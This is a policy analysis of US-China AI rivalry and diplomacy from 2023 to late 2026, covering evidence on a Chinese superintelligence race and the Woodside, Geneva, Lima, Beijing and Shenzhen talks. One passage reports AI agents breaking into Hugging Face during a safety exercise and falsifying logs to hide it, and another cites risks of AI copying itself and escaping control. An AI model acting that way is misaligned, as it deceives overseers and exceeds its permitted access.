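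State spending follows the same pattern. In January 2025, state investors created an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), less than a tenth of even the low figure for Stargate. A state fund for the chip industry, set up the year before, was more than five times as large. The government has also been building a network of computing centres since 2022, many of them in western provinces with cheap electricity, to serve customers in the east. These figures show where the government is willing to spend openly, but they leave out local subsidies, loans from state banks and anything secret, so they cannot rule out a programme.

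Triolo claims that the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. However, a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek, the company behind some of China's best-known models, appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. But because DeepSeek releases its models openly, an army office could install one without asking the company. The records are good evidence that the military uses commercial AI. They would be evidence of a superintelligence project only if they included military payments to train larger models than commercial customers wanted.

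Chinese companies have made the clearest statements about superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that AGI was only a beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, several times the size of the state's AI fund, and Wu said it would spend more. DeepSeek's founder has also said that AGI is his aim.

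Such ambitions aren't rare. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries. American executives also talk this way. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief and one of the three people who proposed MAIM, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu's speech about a future that needs enormous amounts of it was also a sales pitch. But if Wu meant what he said, an American official could reasonably call Alibaba's work a strategic project.

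### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study AI policy, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They found that most of the influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority and might not want it. They wanted AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports, so they backed its use in companies large and small. The government was also promising private firms more protection and less state control, which would be unusual if it were preparing a state-run project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project.

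Instead, they described a race among American companies that use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue for less regulation and more energy infrastructure. Rendall and colleagues similarly compare the AI industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

There is also a serious case that China is racing. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, the standard Chinese term for AGI. Two years later Xi told the same body to pursue self-reliance in AI through the "new whole-nation system", which mobilises ministries, companies and universities behind one technology. China developed its nuclear weapons and first satellite under an older version of this system. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading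 AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. Wu's speech came after that. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they refer readers to an October 2025 NBC News report about Chinese talk of superintelligence.

Each of these signs has another possible explanation, though none is certain. The Politburo's term can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks, and the leadership has not made it a public target. Xi's remarks covered chips and basic software, which American export controls had made urgent. Officials might keep researchers at home because they fear arrests or leaks of trade secrets. Still, four ambiguous signs together should worry an analyst more than a single one would.

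Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's method also lends some support to the opposing view, because they rely mainly on public policies and the views of advisers, where a secret programme would be least likely to show up. Their evidence has also aged, since an adviser who thought AGI was distant in 2025 may have changed his mind after more than a year of stronger models.

Much of the disagreement arises because "China" can mean the state or its companies. Several Chinese companies say they want AGI or superintelligence and compete hard for it, but there is little public evidence that the state is directing them towards it. On that evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are probably right about the state, and an American official can't prove them wrong by quoting Alibaba, because their claim is about the government. But the state could adopt the companies' goal quickly, since it has the data centres, the engineers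 and a tested way of mobilising them, so an estimate from last year may soon be out of date.

### Three estimates that went wrong

American and British scientists had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. The United States responded with a project that cost about $2 billion at the time and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. But the German army lost interest in 1942, after concluding that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war. German researchers received roughly a thousandth of the American sum and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

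The Allies judged Germany's ability accurately but misjudged its decision about the bomb, because they assumed that German physicists and generals had reasoned as they had. It would be a similar mistake today to conclude that Beijing must be building superintelligence because it has the talent and Americans in its place would. The German case also shows that correcting such a mistake may change little. In November 1944 an Allied team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb, but the American project continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only one of its scientists known to have left for that reason.

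The "missile gap" was an overestimate of the number of Soviet missiles. In 1960, the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 200 long-range missiles ready by the middle of 1961, while the CIA expected 150 and the Army and Navy expected 50. In September 1961, using new satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true figure was probably about four, and the United States had been ahead all along.

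Analysts had worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed they would build that many. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimate. Clayton is in a similar position now, since he oversees the agencies that estimate China's progress and leads the committee meant to keep America ahead. Chief executives who talk about superintelligence to sell computing power may be encouraging overestimates today, as Khrushchev did.

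Satellite photographs settled the dispute over the missile gap because missile launchers are large and easy to count. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. Better photographs would therefore help less in assessing a country's AI than they did in assessing its missiles.

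In January 2025 Americans made the opposite mistake. DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in steps, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's best released model of that kind on several tests. A week later Nvidia, the American company that makes most advanced AI chips, lost 17% of its market value, almost $600 billion, in a day. Many people had assumed that export controls on chips would keep Chinese developers well behind. They had judged progress by access to chips, and so missed how much DeepSeek's engineers could do with weaker ones.

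DeepSeek had hidden very little. It had shown a preview of R1 in November and published the underlying model, V3, with a technical report in December. People who overlooked these public releases might well overlook a model developed in secret.

Some then overcorrected. DeepSeek had reported that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, but headlines presented this as the cost of the whole effort. Triolo took V3 and R1 as proof that Chinese firms could build advanced models despite the controls. Clark, whose company wants strict controls, said in May 2025 that people had over-hyped DeepSeek and that it might become a closer competitor if it had far more computing power. Both could be right, because engineers can find ways to use fewer chips and still get better results with more of them.

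### How to check an estimate

In each of these mistakes, people settled on one explanation early and then looked for facts that fitted it. To counter this habit, Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation before looking at the evidence, checks each fact against all of them, and tries to disprove explanations instead of confirming a favourite.

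For China, the list might start with three possibilities: the state mainly wants to spread AI through the economy, companies are racing towards superintelligence for their own reasons, or the state has a hidden programme. More than one can be true. The table compares some of the evidence with each.

| Evidence | State wants AI in wide use | Companies race on their own | Hidden state programme |
|---|---|---|---|
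| AI Plus targets | Expected | Possible | Possible, as cover |
| Alibaba's speech on superintelligence | Possible | Expected | Possible |
| Crash effort on chips | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Advice to researchers not to visit the US | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| Best known models released openly | Expected | Possible | Surprising, unless better ones exist |

The chip effort may be the most alarming item, but it doesn't help in choosing between the explanations because all of them predict it. The open releases are evidence against a hidden programme, but only weak evidence, because the state could be keeping a stronger model to itself.

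The analyst should then list the evidence that would distinguish between the explanations. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, used evidence of this kind in 1942. He noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to warn him about a bomb. A modern equivalent would be several top Chinese researchers leaving their companies and no longer publishing, all within the same few months, while new data centres filled up with chips but had no customers. If only one researcher disappeared, they could have joined a start-up. Writing this list in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever turned up was the decisive sign. The list can also be the starting point for calculating a probability.

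A second team should then use the same evidence to argue the opposite. If the first team thinks a site serves online shoppers, the second should make the best case that it serves a secret programme, and vice versa. In Beijing, one team might argue that the Super Intelligence Force is the public face of an American project, and another that it is only a committee, despite its name.

The choice of team members matters. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet strength, and nearly all of them already believed that the agency was too relaxed. When Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines, it suggested that the system might already be in service, undetected. If a team reasoned this way about a Chinese data centre, no inspection could reassure it. Before the teams begin, each should have to write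 down what would convince it that it was wrong.

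## What the official talks have produced since 2023

If an analyst cannot tell what a building in the other country is for, officials could in principle ask their counterparts. American and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, but officials have seldom done so. By the time of the Shenzhen summit three years later, they had held one publicly announced meeting on AI alone, and it went badly. Most of what they have agreed on AI came from summits that also covered tariffs, fentanyl and Taiwan.

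### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Relations had been very poor at the start of that year. The Carnegie Endowment's history of Biden's China policy (2026) lists a private "strategic channel" between Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, among the steps towards the meeting. The White House said the leaders wanted to address the risks of advanced AI systems through talks between the governments. Beijing said they had agreed to set up such talks. Neither side published a list of topics.

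The Los Angeles Times later reported that Xi and Wang had seemed to seriously want a permanent hotline between the capitals for AI emergencies. Neither government mentioned a hotline in its public summary of the meeting, and the idea did not appear in an official text for almost three years.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's North American department, led the Chinese one. The Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, including the possibility that people could lose control of it. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed this as an academic worry and quickly turned the conversation to American export controls.

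The two governments issued separate statements afterwards and announced no agreement. The Chinese statement complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry, which confirms that the restrictions came up but not that they dominated the meeting. The governments did not hold a second round.

Two former American officials explain the failure differently. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology "as being a trap". He also thinks they were sincere about the science and less preoccupied with AGI than Americans were, so talk of losing control of it seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its risks. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it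 chose to be.

Washington couldn't tell from the talks whether evidence of the danger might have changed the conversation, as Sullivan's view implies, or whether the Chinese delegation understood the danger well enough and didn't want to discuss it with the country restricting its chips, as Remler's does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that people in Washington still wonder whether China's focus on practical uses is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". The meeting might have eased this suspicion, but it gave people who held it something new to interpret.

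Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. By then each country had co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) refers to "a candid and constructive dialogue on AI", which makes the Geneva talks sound better than they were. Diplomats often use such adjectives whether or not a meeting went well.

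The important outcome in Lima was the two leaders' statement that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that military AI should be developed prudently. China's foreign ministry reported the same points, so the evidence for the agreement doesn't come from only one government. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

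The agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though it is often made to sound broader. The Los Angeles Times, for example, describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Either country could still let AI watch for incoming missiles, judge whether a radar signal is real and recommend a response, as long as a person gives the order. A president with a few minutes to act on a machine's mistaken warning would still be in control in the sense the leaders meant. The leaders set up no way to check compliance. Neither country had announced any wish to let a machine launch its missiles, so the promise required little of them. The agreement also has no bearing on whether either country is building superintelligence.

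### The lapse, and the effect of Mythos

During the transition, Sullivan urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue. He told the Los Angeles Times that the team was "far more laissez-faire" and did not seem very interested. Officials held no further round in 2025. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, the Chinese summary listed AI among possible areas of cooperation, but this produced no results at the time.

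The American attitude changed in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, a restricted-access model made by Anthropic. People in government and industry regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and hospitals. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

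Much of this account of Chinese alarm comes from Americans, and the alarm may have had more than one cause. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that leaders of top Chinese labs had complained for months about their shortage of computing power. A Chinese official could have feared that the model might damage a power grid, or that China would fall further behind the United States. The first fear is a reason to set up a hotline, while the second is also a reason for China to build its own equivalent of Mythos.

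Many in Washington still opposed talks. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told the newspaper that almost no American policymakers supported formal discussions with China on governing AI, because they saw a race that only one country could win. In an April memo, the White House's science office had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, which means training cheaper models to copy them, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving this.

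The Americans went to Beijing wanting a channel, but a senior official told reporters that its form and level of formality were "yet to be determined". The Chinese foreign ministry declined to discuss the subject beforehand. An account published by Fudan University interpreted even this reticence as a hint that diplomats on both sides were pushing AI as a key agenda item.

Trump and Xi met in mid-May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed, in reply to a question at a daily briefing, that they had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said so. Guo gave no date, agenda or names, and he did not mention an emergency channel. In effect,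 the two leaders had returned to the promise they made at Woodside two and a half years earlier.

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new dialogue channels would deliver. But the summit set an informal deadline. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn, and officials generally want something to announce when a head of state arrives.

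### New York and Washington, September 2026

Ministers discussed AI at a trade meeting before that visit, although reports conflicted over whether they had held talks on AI. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on Sunday 20 September, together with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and China's trade negotiator Li Chenggang. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes economic consultations at which the two teams also discussed AI. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* describes an agreement that day to set up a dialogue, which suggests that the dialogue had not begun. None of these reports mentions a separate ministerial meeting on AI.

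The confusion continued in later coverage. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* refers to both the "next round" of discussions and the "first discussions" in November. Both governments afterwards wrote of the "next exchange", so they evidently thought one had already happened. The New York meeting is the most likely candidate, although they could also have meant the conversation between Trump and Xi.

In New York the Americans asked for what Bessent called a "notification mechanism" for incidents that affect national security. He told reporters the United States wanted a shared view of common goals and threats, and more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Greer said export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. That subject had dominated the Geneva talks, and its absence may explain why the New York talks went more smoothly, but the dispute over export controls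 was left unresolved.

Bessent also told reporters that the talks would be called the "US-China AI dialogue". Trump announced his new name for AI two days later, and by the end of the week the White House was using a different name for the talks.

Bessent's remarks that month would have made American intentions hard for a Chinese official to judge. The Business Times reports that he had recently warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. He had also told a news outlet that the administration was open to discussing shared risks. He may well have meant both, since a government can want to win the race and still want a way to communicate with its rival.

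Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told Trump they could continue the AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of the technology. Before the meeting, Trump had posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, as Khaleej Times reported. China's foreign ministry had given that claim some support a few days earlier. According to The Business Times, it dismissed as "fear-mongering" American executives' calls for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development for safety. Neither government wanted an agreement to slow down, and they did not reach one.

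### The two September texts

The leaders signed no joint statement on AI. The White House published its account late on 25 September, Washington time, and China published its own the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage in full, and the Chinese passage is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both passages have three sentences that follow the same order.

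| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the talks | "The two countries established" the dialogue | "The two sides agree on the establishment of" the dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" |
| Timing | "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | "The next exchange will occur in November 2026" |
| Channel | "also agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel" | "also agree to establish a bilateral communication channel" |

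Apart from the American "SI" and the Chinese "AI", the passages match so closely that officials must have negotiated the wording. Xinhua's English service seems to have moved closer to the American text during the day. Its first bulletin had "the next round to be held in November", while the full list, issued about four and a half hours later, used the American phrase "next exchange".

Two differences remain between the American and Chinese texts. In the American text the dialogue already exists, whereas in the Chinese text the two sides have agreed to create it. This could be due to translation, or the Chinese side may have been unwilling to describe a body with no members as established. The Americans also wrote "by" November where the Chinese wrote "in" November. A session in early November would probably have satisfied both wordings, but one in October would have satisfied only the American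 wording, and one on 20 November arguably only the Chinese.

More importantly, the shared wording requires little of either government. Governments can "exchange views" by reading prepared statements aloud. The wording doesn't mention frontier models, tests, data centres or superintelligence in the technical sense, and neither government promised to tell the other about any project. The promise of a channel is firmer, because a channel either exists or doesn't, but it came without operating rules.

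The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This is separate from the AI channel, though a cyberattack carried out by AI could plausibly be handled through either. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship less dependent on the two presidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up new AI safety channel*, 2026).

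Trump soon cast doubt on how much information would pass through these arrangements. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said that it led China in AI by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Six days earlier Bessent had said that more transparency was very important. The two remarks are probably compatible, with Bessent referring to news of accidents and Trump to the technology itself. But a government that fears the other side has a secret project would want information about the technology.

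### Bessent's speech and the chip rule

Bessent came closest to naming the problem of misreading in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

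None of this is in the September texts. An exchange on testing would go further than an exchange of views, because engineers would have to describe what they look for in a model and what would worry them. If Americans learned that Chinese testers checked for signs of self-improvement, they would know that somebody in Beijing took the possibility seriously. But Bessent was describing what the American side expected, and China had not published anything similar. He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

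The Straits Times wrote of a dialogue on "superintelligence", as one word, although Bessent was using the administration's term for AI in general.

Six days later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Export controls had mainly limited which chips could enter China. Chinese companies could get round them by renting time on chips in overseas data centres, which the new rules cover. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

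The rule's timing looks poor, three days before the presidents met, although Washington may have wanted it settled before the meeting. The rule also shows the limits of keeping export controls off the agenda. American officials can treat safety and chips as separate subjects, but the Chinese delegation in Geneva did not, and the new rule gives Chinese officials little reason to start. The rule may also make misreading more likely. When a company rents chips abroad, their foreign owner holds invoices and electricity records, from which American officials can sometimes learn what the chips are for. If the company moves the same work to a site in Inner Mongolia, those officials will have to rely on satellite photographs.

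### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese summary, which Global Times drew from Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The newspaper's account does not describe this as a new agreement or mention military decisions.

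The Americans described much more. Back in Washington the next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, the Associated Press reported. He said they had agreed "because there really is no third place", and added that whichever side wins the race wins. Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS told the Associated Press that trust was very low and that neither country had much reason to restrict itself if it expected the other not to.

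Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC the same day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. If China confirmed the agreement, it would go well beyond the Lima sentence, which covers only nuclear weapons.

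Bessent's claim calls for caution because only the US reported the agreement after Shenzhen, whereas both governments had reported it in Lima. A Chinese official could have left the point out to keep the summary short, or because the army had not approved it. Xi may also have repeated his usual formula about human control and Bessent may have taken it to cover weapons, which is the kind of misunderstanding Bessent had told the New York audience the dialogue was meant to prevent.

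The scope of the supposed agreement is unclear even in his own words, since he spoke first of "any" military decision and then of "major" actions. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would break the broader version but perhaps not the narrower one. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because an officer who switches on a system in the morning has been involved in whatever it does that afternoon.

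Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three leaders affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The passages the Associated Press quoted don't mention AI, but that dialogue would be an obvious place to say what human control of a launch decision means in practice, and to bring in Russia, which had no part in the Lima agreement.

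### Whether the dialogue has started work

By 21 November, neither government had published a list of the dialogue's members, and the reports from Shenzhen did not describe any session. China's commerce ministry had named Bessent and He as the officials who would set it up, but both also handle tariffs, farm goods and rare earths, so they are unlikely to run it from week to week.

Whether the governments kept their promise of an exchange in November depends on what they meant by one. The Korea Times suggested in September that they meant the meeting between Trump and Xi. If so, they kept the promise by raising AI alongside trade, Taiwan and drugs. If they meant a meeting of specialists, there is no public sign of one. It could have happened privately, as early talks on awkward subjects often do, but private talks do less to calm analysts who are not told about them.

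Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in mid-December, at Trump's golf club near Miami. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda and that sources described the event as a setting for the two presidents to meet. AsiaOne's report lists tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce among the issues left for Miami. It does not list AI, although either leader could raise it. A date for a first working session and a list of attendees would be better evidence of progress than another statement about human control.

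The table sorts the commitments made so far. "Agreed in text" means both governments published the same commitment, "claimed by one side" means only one did, and "not yet carried out" means there was no public sign of implementation by 21 November 2026.

| Commitment | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI | Woodside, November 2023 | Agreed in text; one round held, in Geneva |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Lima, November 2024 | Agreed in text; no means of checking |
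| SI Dialogue, or China–U.S. AI Dialogue | Beijing, May 2026; Washington, September 2026 | Agreed in text; working sessions not yet carried out |
| Incident channel | Washington, September 2026 | Agreed in text; not yet carried out |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | Chinese text, September 2026 | Claimed by one side (China); not yet carried out |
| Exchange of practices for testing models | Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | Claimed by one side (United States); not yet carried out |
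| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, after Shenzhen | Claimed by one side (United States) |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, after Shenzhen | Claimed by one side (United States); no content published |

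## Choosing the agenda, the negotiators and the level of the talks

The United States and China have promised each other a dialogue on AI but have not said who will take part or what they will discuss. That could mean monthly technical meetings or two speeches a year, and some people in each country would prefer no dialogue.

### Whether to talk at all

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, accepts that dialogue could build some confidence, but he told the panel covered by VOA that the limited results of September's summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. A sceptic in Washington might add that American officials could reveal what their best models can do in return for promises they can't check. In China, too, a scholar quoted in Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* argues that the great powers lack even the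 minimal political trust that rules on military AI would need.

Talks can be useful even if the two governments do not trust each other. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that leaders who know nothing about the other country's tests and safeguards will assume that it has abandoned safety to win a race. American officials could not rely on a Chinese official's assurance that his government takes a danger "very seriously", but through dialogue they would often find out whether anyone on the other side had thought hard about it.

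This would only partly relieve the fear of a secret project, because a delegation that can discuss self-improving AI in detail may come from a country that is being careful or from one that is building it.

McGuire's warning seems a better reason to keep the agenda short than to avoid talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest place to start is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. If that conversation achieves nothing, it will have taken a few days of officials' time.

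### Who should lead

Bessent and He Lifeng are the obvious choices to lead the talks because they already negotiate with each other. In his November speech, Bessent discussed AI alongside the results of their trade talks, which include two new boards for trade and investment and a framework for $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Ministers with their presidents' attention can get a decision quickly, and can add an hour on AI to a trade meeting that will happen anyway. Bessent also has his own reason to care about AI, as he has warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks, according to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026).

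A Treasury lead also has drawbacks. The Treasury runs American sanctions, and Bessent raised the possibility of using them against Chinese AI companies after one of them, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model. Tsinghua CISS reports that China's commerce ministry responded with accusations of double standards and "AI hegemony". Chinese officials would therefore be discussing their companies' models with the official who might sanction those companies. Trade negotiators are also used to exchanging concessions on one issue for concessions on another, so AI safety could become part of a deal over goods such as soybeans.

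The Treasury doesn't control chip exports either; the Commerce Department does. Bessent has spoken of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, though he played them down after Shenzhen, as The Straits Times reported. Weapons are even further outside his responsibilities. A defence official would probably have asked for a written version of the military AI agreement that Bessent announced, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the summit included it.

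Diplomats could run the talks instead. The State Department and China's foreign ministry know how to draft a text both sides can accept, and Sun Xiaobo already handles AI for the foreign ministry. But neither ministry can give a laboratory orders. Singer also blames part of the failure in Geneva on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy specialists.

Regulators and scientists would know more about the models. The United States could send Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, with testers from the Commerce Department. The closest Chinese equivalent is probably the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. Four months after Geneva, a safety framework written under its guidance acknowledged that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. The 2025 edition added the risk of a sudden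 leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials from that agency would find it hard to dismiss loss of control as an academic worry, but the Americans would have to get used to negotiating with China's chief internet censor.

Security officials are the most likely to know about a secret project, but they are also the least likely to discuss it. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger Chinese infrastructure, so he has reason to want information about them. His natural counterpart is Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence. Both would probably use the meetings to collect intelligence, and each would suspect the other of doing so.

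Military officers will have to settle what human control of a weapon means in practice. But they are a poor choice to lead the whole dialogue, because Beijing tends to suspend military contacts when relations worsen, as it did after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

It may be best for Bessent and He to keep the political lead and appoint deputies from the agencies that test and regulate AI, who would meet without them. Military questions could go to the officers due to write the memorandum on crisis communication. But the agenda has to come first. In July 2026 Chinese officials were still asking what the talks would cover, partly to decide whom to send, according to Perfil's *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*.

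### Which experts attend, and whether companies do

Each delegation needs people who have tested frontier models themselves. The two sides could exchange names and topics a few weeks ahead so that engineers aren't paired with tariff lawyers.

The people who know the models best work for the companies that build them. Singer wants the US government to work closely with those companies, which can also warn officials when a harmless-sounding answer would reveal a trade secret. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, proposes a working group that would include companies and independent safety groups from both countries.

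The objection to including company engineers is that companies have their own interests, and Anthropic is an example. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, complains that a technology company has no business advising Washington on how to contain China's AI. An analysis from Fudan University describes suspicions that the company's calls for a slowdown help its plans to sell shares. Chinese delegates could therefore distrust much of what Anthropic's engineers told them, even if it was informative. Americans would have similar doubts about an Alibaba engineer who had to speak in front of Chinese officials.

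Company staff could attend when the subject is an incident they handled, and leave when governments discuss obligations. The Center for American Progress suggests opening the talks with a technical briefing on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VOA reports that nearly 700 software agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI's engineers could answer questions better than diplomats could. Helen Toner of Georgetown, a former OpenAI board member, thinks that honestly showing China such evidence would be a powerful way to influence it.

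### What to put on the table

The most modest proposal is for each government to tell the other about serious AI incidents. Even this would require some domestic lawmaking. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents to them, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Washington has floated the weaker idea of asking American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. Incident notices could keep an accident from looking like an attack, but they would not reveal a secret project that had no accidents.

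An exchange of testing methods would reveal a little more. Singer suggests comparing how each country organises red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave before its release. He would not let either side explain how it extracts sensitive data from a model, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. China could contribute to this exchange, as Shanghai AI Lab has designed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

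Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" would make such exchanges routine. Each country would make its AI safer for its own reasons, regardless of what the other did, and they would share information about threats and good practice. He treats binding agreements as a bonus. Because neither government would have to move first, the plan answers Ilaria Mazzocco's objection that neither country has much reason to restrict itself if it expects the other not to.

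The plan is difficult to apply when deciding what to share. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, even with an adversary, but such figures aren't available for real techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. The method grew partly out of safety research, then helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Sheehan also concedes that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

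The Center for American Progress wanted five results from the September talks:

1. an emergency line;
2. a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
3. a working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions to pace AI;
4. a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public;
5. a statement by both presidents about the risk of losing control.

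The September texts contain a promise of the line and a date for more talks, but nothing about pacing.

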